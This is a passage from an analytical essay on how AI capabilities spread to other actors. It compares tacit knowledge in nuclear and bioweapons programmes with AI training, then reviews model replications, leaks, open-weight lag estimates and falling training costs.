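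*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises the history for newspaper readers. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In June 1945 one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it, with Stalin's full support, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the first bomb.

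Missing skill may not account for all of these delays. The Soviet Union also had to build an industry to make the nuclear material in a country wrecked by war, and it is hard to say how much of the four years that took. Livermore is a better comparison because it was in the same country as Los Alamos and had access to all of Los Alamos's written knowledge. According to Dennis, Livermore's first two tests still failed, and one did not knock down the tower that held the device. But its designers had deliberately tried new materials and techniques, which could also explain the failures.

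Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but makes early failures more likely and adds cost and time. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly concede that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

### Biological weapons and a Japanese cult

Biological weapons seem to depend on practice even more. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) compares the large American and Soviet programmes with smaller ones, including those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The right information and experts did not guarantee success in any of them. Success also depended heavily on how managers organised the work and whether people could learn from one another. Secret programmes did worse at this because their members could not share what they knew freely.

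Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, discuss her later book on the subject. Living organisms change and react to handling, so written instructions are less reliable for them than for a metal. Laboratory workers also adapt standard procedures and rarely record the changes. When the United States and the Soviet Union moved work between sites, they ran into long delays and repeated failures. Aum also lost know-how when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

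The same history also contains contrary evidence. The Soviet programme was badly run, but it still produced tons of biological agents. According to Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, Aum's biological work was the most extensive by any non-state group discovered so far. It failed repeatedly, but the cult was not deterred. The cult was better at chemistry, and in 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

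Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, said when presenting it that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow the recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), found that persistence was the key to making sarin. Fox News' *Study* reported its warning that even groups that look marginal can succeed if they have luck and enough time for trial and error.

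The importance of tacit knowledge varies from one technology to another and can fall over time. Dennis describes how PCR, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine, so users now need only learn to operate it. Eden wonders whether newer gene-editing tools will similarly reduce the tacit knowledge needed to make biological weapons, which would weaken Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's conclusions.

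### Where AI is easier to copy

At small scale, AI resembles Danzig's recipe more than his bacteria. A computer runs code exactly as written, so training a small model with an existing program depends far less on the skill of the person running it than a laboratory procedure does. Programmers also routinely use software that records every change to the code, which avoids the unrecorded changes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in laboratories.

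Training language models is also easy to practice. The Livermore physicists could never test their bomb, but a beginner can repeat Karpathy's GPT-2 run in an afternoon, change a setting and try again. Beginners can pick up a lot of tacit knowledge this way without meeting an expert, and AI agents now supply some of the skill they lack.

Copying a finished model takes even less practice, because its weights are a file. Someone who stole the weights would not have to build the model. Soviet designers still had to build the bomb after Klaus Fuchs passed them the plans, so the plans saved the Soviet Union less time than one might expect.

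### What happened when Meta trained OPT-175B

Training a large model from scratch is harder to learn by reading. Companies usually publish their final method and leave out most of what went wrong. Meta made an exception in 2022 with OPT-175B, a model its researchers designed to match GPT-3. The company released the 114-page logbook in which the on-call engineers had recorded their problems.

Meta's team took most of the settings for its OPT model from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). They trained the model on 992 GPUs over about two months. Hardware failures forced them to stop the run by hand at least 35 times, test the machines, remove the faulty ones and continue from the last saved copy. The team replaced more than 100 machines and estimates that the software restarted the run automatically at least another 70 times.

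The other main problem was mathematical. The model's measured error should fall gradually during training, but several times it shot up and did not recover. The engineers found that they could rescue the run by going back to an earlier copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the software adjusts the weights at each step. They also had to work out how far back to go. Two warning signs were the size of the signals in the model's last layer and a scaling factor that keeps the chips from rounding very small numbers to zero. If the signals were still growing or the factor had already collapsed, the restarted run was likely to fail again.

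The team found other fixes by trial and error. Tightening the limit on how much a single step could change the weights helped early on. They also tried a simpler method of adjusting the weights, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. A newer version of one software library made the run faster and more stable.

The original plan was for the learning rate to rise briefly and then decline steadily, but the team changed it by hand many times. A reader who had only the plan would probably have run into similar trouble without knowing how to fix it.

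The team lost weeks to these problems. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the run, estimates that the machines were doing useful work only 52 to 59% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because the calculation assumes that the chips always ran at the best speed Meta reported. The model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard language tasks, did worse on three, and had erratic results on the other three.

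The logbook is good evidence that large runs require skill that the GPT-3 paper did not convey, but weaker evidence that this skill is a serious barrier. Meta's engineers learned it during the run, and their model performed about as well as GPT-3. But they were experienced and worked at one of the world's largest AI companies. Novices might have taken much longer, or run out of money before finishing.

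Learning by practice also takes more resources than a single training run. Meta AI notes in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that the experiments before a final run can use ten times as many resources as the run itself, and that most published figures omit them. Small experiments catch some problems but not all. Zhang and colleagues left out parts of a public dataset because they seemed to make a much smaller model unstable. However, the engineering conference @Scale's summary of a talk on building OPT-175B lists the limits of applying small-scale results to large runs among the main topics.

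### From logbooks to courses and software

Once engineers write such lessons down, the next team does not have to rediscover them. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists public logbooks from several large runs and calls them one of the best sources for learning to deal with instability. By August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) was teaching lessons from real runs on the laboratory's supercomputers, in a course for people who knew such machines but might never have trained a large language model. The topics include hardware failures, saving copies of a run and restarting it automatically.

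Much of the skill has also been built into software, as it was with PCR. Slides from a June 2026 talk, sam.onl (2026), compare OPT-175B with Llama 3 405B, a later Meta model. The Llama run used about 16,000 GPUs for 54 days and failed 419 times, about once every three hours. Automatic systems handled 99% of the failures, leaving about four for people. The OPT team stepped in at least 35 times with a sixteenth as many chips. The comparison is rough, because the chips were different and the two teams may have counted failures differently, but the reduction in manual work is large.

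It is less clear how quickly the skill behind today's frontier models spreads. Part of what outsiders lack is secret rather than tacit. A company could write down its best training method without publishing it, and a thief or a departing employee could then pass the document on in minutes. Tacit skill spreads mainly when the people who have it move. A rich company or a government can hire engineers from a leading laboratory, much as Tuve hired his Berkeley graduate. A small group that has to hide its work would find it harder to hire them, and according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley it would also be worse at sharing whatever skill it had.

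Little of the skill needed to build a model at GPT-2's level remains unwritten. For human-level AI, much depends on whether Byrnes is right that one gaming card is enough. If he is, most of the skill recorded in Meta's logbook would be irrelevant, since there would be no cluster of a thousand chips to keep running. Experiments would be cheap, and outsiders could learn by trying. Tacit knowledge would then offer the least protection in the scenario that worries him most, although a new kind of learning program might still require rare practical skill for the first few years.

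## How quickly others have reproduced leading language models

Someone trying to match a leading model may lack chips, money, practical skill or a method the developer has kept secret. The history of language models since 2019 gives a rough idea of how long these obstacles last, because developers announce their models on known dates and other people test them.

### Six routes

Diffusion is the spread of models, code, data and methods from the actor that first had them to others. It can happen by six routes:

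- open publication, when the developer releases something or agrees to its release;
- replication, when someone else trains a new model from scratch to match an existing one;
- incremental research, when a team makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better model;
- independent discovery, when two teams have the same idea without learning it from each other;
- a leak, when a person with legitimate access passes on something the developer wanted to restrict;
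- theft, when a hacker or a spy takes it.

Ben Cottier used four of these categories in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study of GPT-3 and eight similar models. He left out leaks and theft, which did not seem to have played a part by 2022. He counted a model as a replication only if it had the same design as the original and scored within 2% of it on the same tests.

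A model spreads much faster when its weights become available than when only a description does, because people working from a paper alone still have to find the data, chips and engineers.

### GPT-2: two students and free computing

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and released the smallest version of the model, which had 124 million weights. OpenAI worried about misuse, so it released the larger versions in stages, with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It hoped researchers would use the time to study each version, and it expected the cost of computing to stop most people from making their own.

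Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer science students who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own full-size version of the model on 22 August. That was six months after OpenAI's announcement and about ten weeks before OpenAI completed its release. Training used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided free through credits for academic users. OpenAI had not published its training text, but its paper described the method for choosing web pages, so the students collected a similar set. They adapted code that another research group had released for a similar model. Their version scored about as well as OpenAI's on most of the tests they ran.

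This case fits the argument about small actors best. Two people with no company behind them matched a leading model within months using public information, although they had the right training and a sponsor for the computing. Gokaslan later said that a high school student with enough money could do it using training code Nvidia had since published, but the next model needed far more money.

### GPT-3: seven months for a rival, two years for a replica

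OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2. The paper included the design and training settings, but OpenAI kept the weights private and let people use the model only through an online service.

DeepMind, then Google's sister company, had a better model called Gopher seven months after GPT-3. According to Cottier's report for Rethink Priorities, the first successful replication was Meta's OPT-175B, which came 23 months after GPT-3. Cottier counted it as equally good, though it did worse than GPT-3 on some tasks. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, and he estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could get access this way.

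His estimates of the cost are below, with the ranges in which he was 90% confident the true values lie.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

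Meta's final training run cost about a seventh of what OpenAI's had, largely because Meta had newer chips that were up to six times as efficient. Each whole project used about four times as much compute as its final run. Meta had warned that experiments can use ten times as much, so Cottier's totals may be low, or Meta's project may have needed fewer experiments because OpenAI had already done many of them.

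#### What held others back

Cottier concluded that compute was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, followed by expertise. He estimated that compute for a typical project cost 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. Suitable people were harder to find than the salaries suggest, because very few had trained a model of that size. He thought money could partly replace skill. With about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the skill and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, a team could afford more mistakes, and around four people with some experience of large models might have been enough.

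Missing knowledge caused shorter delays. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, set out to replicate GPT-3 but never got the compute for a full replica. It got as far as GPT-NeoX-20B, a model about a ninth of the size, using computing power that a cloud company donated. Rethink Priorities estimates that copying the settings from the GPT-3 paper saved EleutherAI about a month. The lack of public training code delayed it by about two months, and the lack of a large enough public dataset and of code for preparing one delayed it by about four weeks. The lack of code delayed Meta, which had more engineers, by only about two weeks. These are one researcher's best guesses, with wide ranges, but even the upper estimates are in months.

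DeepMind and Google, by contrast, already had the chips, the engineers and the ability to collect the data. In Cottier's view, they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and improved so predictably when made larger. Once GPT-3 had shown this, they built their own. Premise 2, that knowledge is the missing part, therefore fits the richest companies of 2020 quite well. Everyone else got most of the knowledge from the GPT-3 paper but still could not afford to use it.

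Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model of its kind came from a company that did AI research and had more than $10 million, or from such a company working with universities or a state body. He knew of none built by a university alone, a very small company, an independent group or a state laboratory. He could have missed a secret project, but it would have needed the same chips.

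Running a model whose weights had been published was far easier than building one. By 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, a model of GPT-3's size that an international collaboration had trained on a French public supercomputer. Cottier estimated that a very good computer science graduate with one relevant course could get it working in three months, and that renting the machines to generate 150 million words in a day would cost $240. He thought that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and talent to run such a model on their own.

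#### The diffusion cascade

Cottier judges that publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up its diffusion the most, followed by sponsored compute and then free software for training large models.

The software is part of what he calls a diffusion cascade. The cascade starts when a developer keeps a model closed and nobody else has everything needed to make one like it. Other groups then publish datasets, smaller models, tools and descriptions of methods. Each of these makes the next group's work easier, until someone can build a similar model. OpenAI, for example, never released the software that spread GPT-3's training across many chips. Nvidia worked out how to do this efficiently and published its code, Megatron-LM. Meta used that code for OPT-175B, and other teams used it for GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM.

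The original developer cannot easily prevent a cascade, because other people produce most of the pieces. Keeping the weights secret does not stop it. Cottier argued that limiting diffusion would also mean holding back datasets and tools, including ones that look harmless by themselves.

#### Would someone else have found it anyway?

Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 paper and its earlier work on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, data and compute, another group would have discovered one or the other within about six months. His 90% range is one to 18 months. DeepMind researchers had already begun training larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, which supports a short delay. But Cottier also calculated that GPT-3 came about 11 months earlier than experts would have expected from the trends of the time, so rivals may have needed longer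 than six months.

Secrecy would have delayed the spread of the idea but not prevented it. Some developers did gain time by withholding papers. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He thinks both delays probably slowed others down significantly.

#### What has changed since 2022

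All of this describes a period that has ended. Cottier did most of the research between April and August 2022. In November of that year he was still 90% confident that nobody could immediately download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3, but within four months people could download one.

The leading developers now publish less. Every developer in Cottier's case studies published the model's design, its settings and details of the training. He gave a 70% chance that the top three developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more closed, and they did. Yet rivals have caught up faster than they did with GPT-3. More companies have large clusters and experienced engineers, and some release the weights of their best models for free. Outsiders who want a strong model today usually download one, which hardly anyone could do in 2020.

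### LLaMA: a leak within about a week

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta published a paper describing the training in some detail, but gave the weights only to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but too many people already had them.

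The largest LLaMA model took about a million GPU-hours to train, but people who downloaded the leaked files paid nothing for that work. According to Meta's paper, even the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3 on most tests, and it could run on a single GPU. A few days after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. Nearly three years after GPT-3, people could run a model roughly as good at home, without a sponsor, a cluster or anyone's permission.

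The LLaMA leak is weak evidence about how well a company can protect weights it keeps to itself. Meta had sent the files to many people outside the company, any one of whom could leak them. A thief who wanted the weights of GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same spring, would have had to break into OpenAI's systems or get help from an insider. In July 2023 Meta let nearly everyone download LLaMA's successor, so the leak brought public access forward by a few months.

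### From OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, a method in which software rewards a model for good answers, and that o1 did better with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the details of this training, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

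On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that did about as well as o1 on difficult mathematics and programming tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1's lag at 130 days, exactly the time between the o1 preview and R1's release. DeepSeek had shown an early version in November 2024, so it may have come close to o1 only about ten weeks after the preview.

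R1 does not fit neatly into any one of the six routes. OpenAI had revealed that the approach worked (an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense), and DeepSeek worked out its own way of doing it. DeepSeek found that it could get long, careful reasoning mainly by rewarding correct final answers to problems that a program can check. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had also used distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, DeepSeek did less of the work by itself than it seemed. DeepSeek published its method, so other groups no longer had to guess how to train such a model.

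#### What the $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek disclosed two costs, and people often quote one of them as if it were the price of the whole project. The first is for V3, the ordinary language model on which the company based R1:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 an hour ≈ $5.6 million.

The second is for turning V3 into R1, which DeepSeek reported in a September 2025 paper in *Nature* took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same price. Together they come to just under $6 million.

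Both figures assume that DeepSeek rented its chips at $2 an hour. The company had its own cluster, and buying the 2,048 GPUs used for V3 would have cost far more than renting them for two months. DeepSeek said the V3 figure excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. Neither figure includes salaries, and the R1 paper lists about 200 contributors. If the whole V3 project took about four times the compute of its final run, as Cottier estimated for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, compute alone would have cost more than $20 million.

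Someone starting from R1's published method and the downloadable V3 weights would have spent much less, and $294,000 plus the cost of their own mistakes is a better guide to their total. The finished model was also cheap to use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of its research, describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, which seems to refer mainly to the price DeepSeek charged customers.

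R1 is strong evidence that a well-equipped company can quickly reproduce an advance whose method is secret. It is much weaker evidence about what individuals can do, because DeepSeek belonged to the founder of a successful hedge fund, had thousands of GPUs and had been training language models for more than a year.

### How far open-weight models trail in 2026

Since R1, most studies of diffusion have compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps. They usually give the difference as a lag in time. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes it as

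gap = D − T,

where D is the day the open-weight model came out and T is the first day that any closed model had scored at least as well. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on one widely used index in June 2026. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the gap was 3.4 months. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag tells a reader how old the matched level is, but not how much better the newest closed model has become.

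Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. They then averaged the gaps between the two dates. Because test scores are noisy, they repeated each comparison many times with randomly resampled scores and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it won at least 5% of the time. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and the average lag rose to six months when the open-weight model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's.

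The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from the results, then compares the leading Chinese and American models over time. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

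Other researchers looked at particular skills. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a similar comparison by Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them.

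| Measured by | Period or date | What the tests cover | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | general ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | five fields, with some non-public tests | about 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | length of tasks | 4.4 months |
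| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | general ability | 93 days |

The newest leader among open-weight models is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka found it was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December only because no better open-weight model had appeared in those 29 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

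It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its launch in 2024, followed by R1 at 130 days and Kimi K3 at 95 days in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four. In hacking, AISI found a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. In Mozilla's fit, the length of task that a model can handle doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which also suggests a narrowing gap. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, but a small change in either rate would change that estimate substantially.

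#### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap between models depends largely on who chooses the tests. In DeepSeek's published results, V4 Pro was about as capable as models released two months earlier. In CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. V4 Pro matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on competition mathematics. On PortBench, a non-public test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it could not have picked tests because V4 Pro did badly on them.

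Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and suggests that their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. Its index depends on public tests, so the four-month average is probably too low.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, also had mixed results. It beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That same month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single distance because doing so hides which abilities the models have.

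Matching a test score is also easier than matching a product. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite its test scores. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that companies pay Anthropic for. If they are right, open-weight models have become more useful since early 2025 even though the lag in months has hardly changed.

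#### Weights without the recipe

Open models can follow closed ones closely even if the knowledge of how to build them spreads more slowly. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. What the developers have published is not enough to train any of these models again.

The leading companies in this group also have a great deal of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, a January 2026 model. That is about 19 times the compute used for GPT-3, but less than a tenth of a speculative estimate for GPT-5, which scored only slightly higher than Kimi K2.5. A developer can evidently catch up within six months without matching the leader's compute, but it still needs far more than two students could borrow.

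Many people cannot run the largest open-weight models at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. That is a better guide to the delay for someone with one gaming PC, while the figures of three to eight months apply to people who can rent or buy several large GPUs.

#### Models that nobody outside has tested

Each lag in the table starts when a closed model came out, but its developer had the model before then. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The measured lag is three months, but the public is seven months behind the company. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 and published it a year later. During that year, anyone comparing public models would have thought GPT-3 was still the best.

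Epoch AI can include only models with enough public test results, and it notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and build complete attacks by itself. The company gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use, so his figures exclude models restricted in this way.

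By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai had released an open-weight model with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's hacking index also gives the two models similar scores, 160 for GLM-5.3 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Holding Mythos Preview back therefore gave defenders about five months before anyone could download a model close to it. By then the best closed models had improved further, scoring 171 in October.

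Companies that publish weights have internal models too. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 online eleven days before the date it had set for releasing the weights, and must have had it for longer. The leading laboratory's lead over a rival may therefore be shorter than its lead over the public. A rogue actor who relies on downloads has to wait for a rival to match the leader's advance and then to publish the weights.

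## Falling training costs and the rising cost of the frontier

A small group that does not want to wait for someone else to release a model has to train its own. The price of matching any particular model falls every year, which makes premise 4, that small actors can turn knowledge into working systems, easier to satisfy. But the leading developers benefit from the same savings and also spend more each year.

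### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues put both developments into one formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Here i is the number of dollars a developer invests in training compute. The function f_h converts dollars into operations, so it depends on the price of hardware. The function f_a converts operations into performance, p, so it depends on how good the methods are. Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as the model's error in predicting the next word. A capability, such as writing working code, is harder to measure and may appear suddenly while performance improves smoothly.

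Spending more on training buys more computing operations, which improve a model's performance. Over time, a dollar buys more operations because chips get cheaper, and the same number of operations gives better performance because researchers find better methods.

The cost of reaching a given level of performance is the value of i at which f_a(f_h(i)) equals that level. When either function improves, this cost falls, so more actors can reach that level. This is the access effect. The same improvement also raises p for a developer with a fixed budget. This is the performance effect, and it helps leaders as well as followers.

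A simplified version shows why a capability can spread while the leaders stay ahead. Let one dollar buy H operations, and let better methods make each operation worth A of the old ones. A developer's effective compute is then

A × H × i.

A leader who spends $100 million has 100 times the effective compute of a follower who spends $1 million. If A × H doubles, both have twice as much, and the ratio is still 100. Once A × H has grown a hundredfold, the follower reaches the level where the leader started, but the leader has also gained a factor of 100, so the follower is still the same number of years behind.

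In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a large investor trains a model with some new capability first, then a company with a moderate budget does, and eventually an individual. If the capability is dangerous, everyone else has the time between the investor's model and the individual's to prepare.

A dangerous capability could appear first in an inexpensive model. Specialised biological models can need much less compute than general ones. Pilz and colleagues cite a figure of about 10^20 FLOP for training AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Eight H100 chips at full speed could do that many operations in three and a half hours.

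### Ceilings, downloads and private methods

The leaders can lose their advantage if performance has a ceiling. The ceiling is sometimes technical, because the training data hold no more information about the task, but more often it is practical. For example, an app that recognises twenty spoken commands is no more useful if it gets better at rare words. The performance effect then brings the leaders very little, while the access effect still lets others catch up. But a tiny lead can be very valuable where people compete directly, as in share trading or a lawsuit.

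The formula also covers only models that people train themselves. Someone who downloads or steals the weights gets the performance without paying i. This is usually much faster than waiting for training to become cheap, because open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months.

Private methods favour the leaders. The simple version assumes everyone has the same A and H, but OpenAI published the design and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which probably cost them less to use than they cost outsiders. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concedes that costs for small developers could therefore fall much more slowly than the usual estimates imply, but argues that these developers would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress reaches the whole field.

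### How long a $100 million result stays expensive

Pilz and colleagues cite two rates. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every 24 months, and better methods halved the compute needed for a fixed result every nine months. The rates add, so the number of times the cost halves in a month is

1/24 + 1/9 ≈ 0.153,

or once every 6.5 months. A fall from $100 million to $1 million is a factor of 100, which takes 6.64 halvings. That comes to about 43 months, or 3.6 years. After another 3.6 years the same result would cost $10,000.

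Both rates come from old data, however. The first is based on GPUs sold between 2006 and 2021, and the second on image recognition between 2012 and 2022.

The rate of hardware improvement seems to have held steady. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds from cloud prices that a dollar bought about 11 times as many operations in 2024 as in 2019, which would be a doubling every 17 months. But the speed it uses for the newer chip, the H100, is about twice what that chip can do with 16-bit numbers. For 16-bit operations alone, the gain is about 5.5-fold in five years, or a doubling every two years.

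Estimates for methods vary much more. In the most commonly cited work, from 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two similar figures, a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of threefold a year based on the falling prices of open models. The lowest estimate, about 1.6-fold a year since 2019 with the training data held fixed, comes from a public contest to train a small GPT-2 quickly.

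At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety institute MIRI, finds a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Its author fitted a line to the models that had used the least training compute to reach each level on a set of tests.

The table combines each estimate with a hardware doubling time of 24 months.

| Estimate of progress in methods | Gain per year | Cost halves every | $100 million falls to $1 million in |
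|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 contest, 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold | 10 months | 5.6 years |
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold | 6.5 months | 3.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| Amodei's guess, 2025 | 4-fold | 4.8 months | 2.7 years |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 1.9 to 2.7 months | 1 to 1.5 years |

MIRI's figure includes post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out, so part of the difference is real progress that the older estimate missed. MIRI's figure may still be too fast for a developer starting from nothing. A cheap recent model may have learned from the outputs of an expensive one whose compute is not counted, and developers can raise test scores by preparing for the tests. About three years seems a reasonable middle estimate, but the range is from one year to nearly six.

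### GPT-2 from $43,000 to $73

The best-documented case is GPT-2. According to Karpathy's note, quoted by Willison, OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours in 2019, at $8 an hour each:

32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000.

Karpathy matched the model for $672 in 2024 and for about $73 in January 2026. He used a different test each time, so the intermediate costs are only roughly comparable. Over the seven years, the cost fell nearly 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year.

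That is a huge fall, but most of the figures in the table imply a faster one. The cost halved about every nine months. If it had halved every six months, as the rate for language models suggests, the run would have cost less than $3 in 2026.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* splits up the saving between 2019 and 2024, starting from a slightly higher original cost of $50,000. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 11. Karpathy's run also needed about a third as many operations, because he had better data and did not go through the same text again and again. That leaves

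$50,000 ÷ 11 ÷ 3 ÷ $672 ≈ 2.25,

which would be the gain from software that keeps the chips busier. The last factor is the least reliable. It depends on how often OpenAI's model went through its training text. The calculation assumes ten times. At twenty, the factor drops below 1, as if software had got worse since 2019.

The later savings also came from many changes. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* lists a faster way to compute the transformer's attention step, a new method of adjusting the weights, changes to the design and a better-filtered collection of web text. He thinks further savings are quite possible. Nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* shows two faster records in the week after the $73 run, one using 8-bit numbers and the other using larger batches of text.

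Better data may have mattered more than better training recipes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public recipes and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer with an old recipe could still benefit from new data.

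All the recipes and datasets in the experiment were public, which matters for premise 3, that the knowledge spreads widely. At this scale, small actors have had nearly everything they needed to benefit from the access effect.

### What the leaders spend

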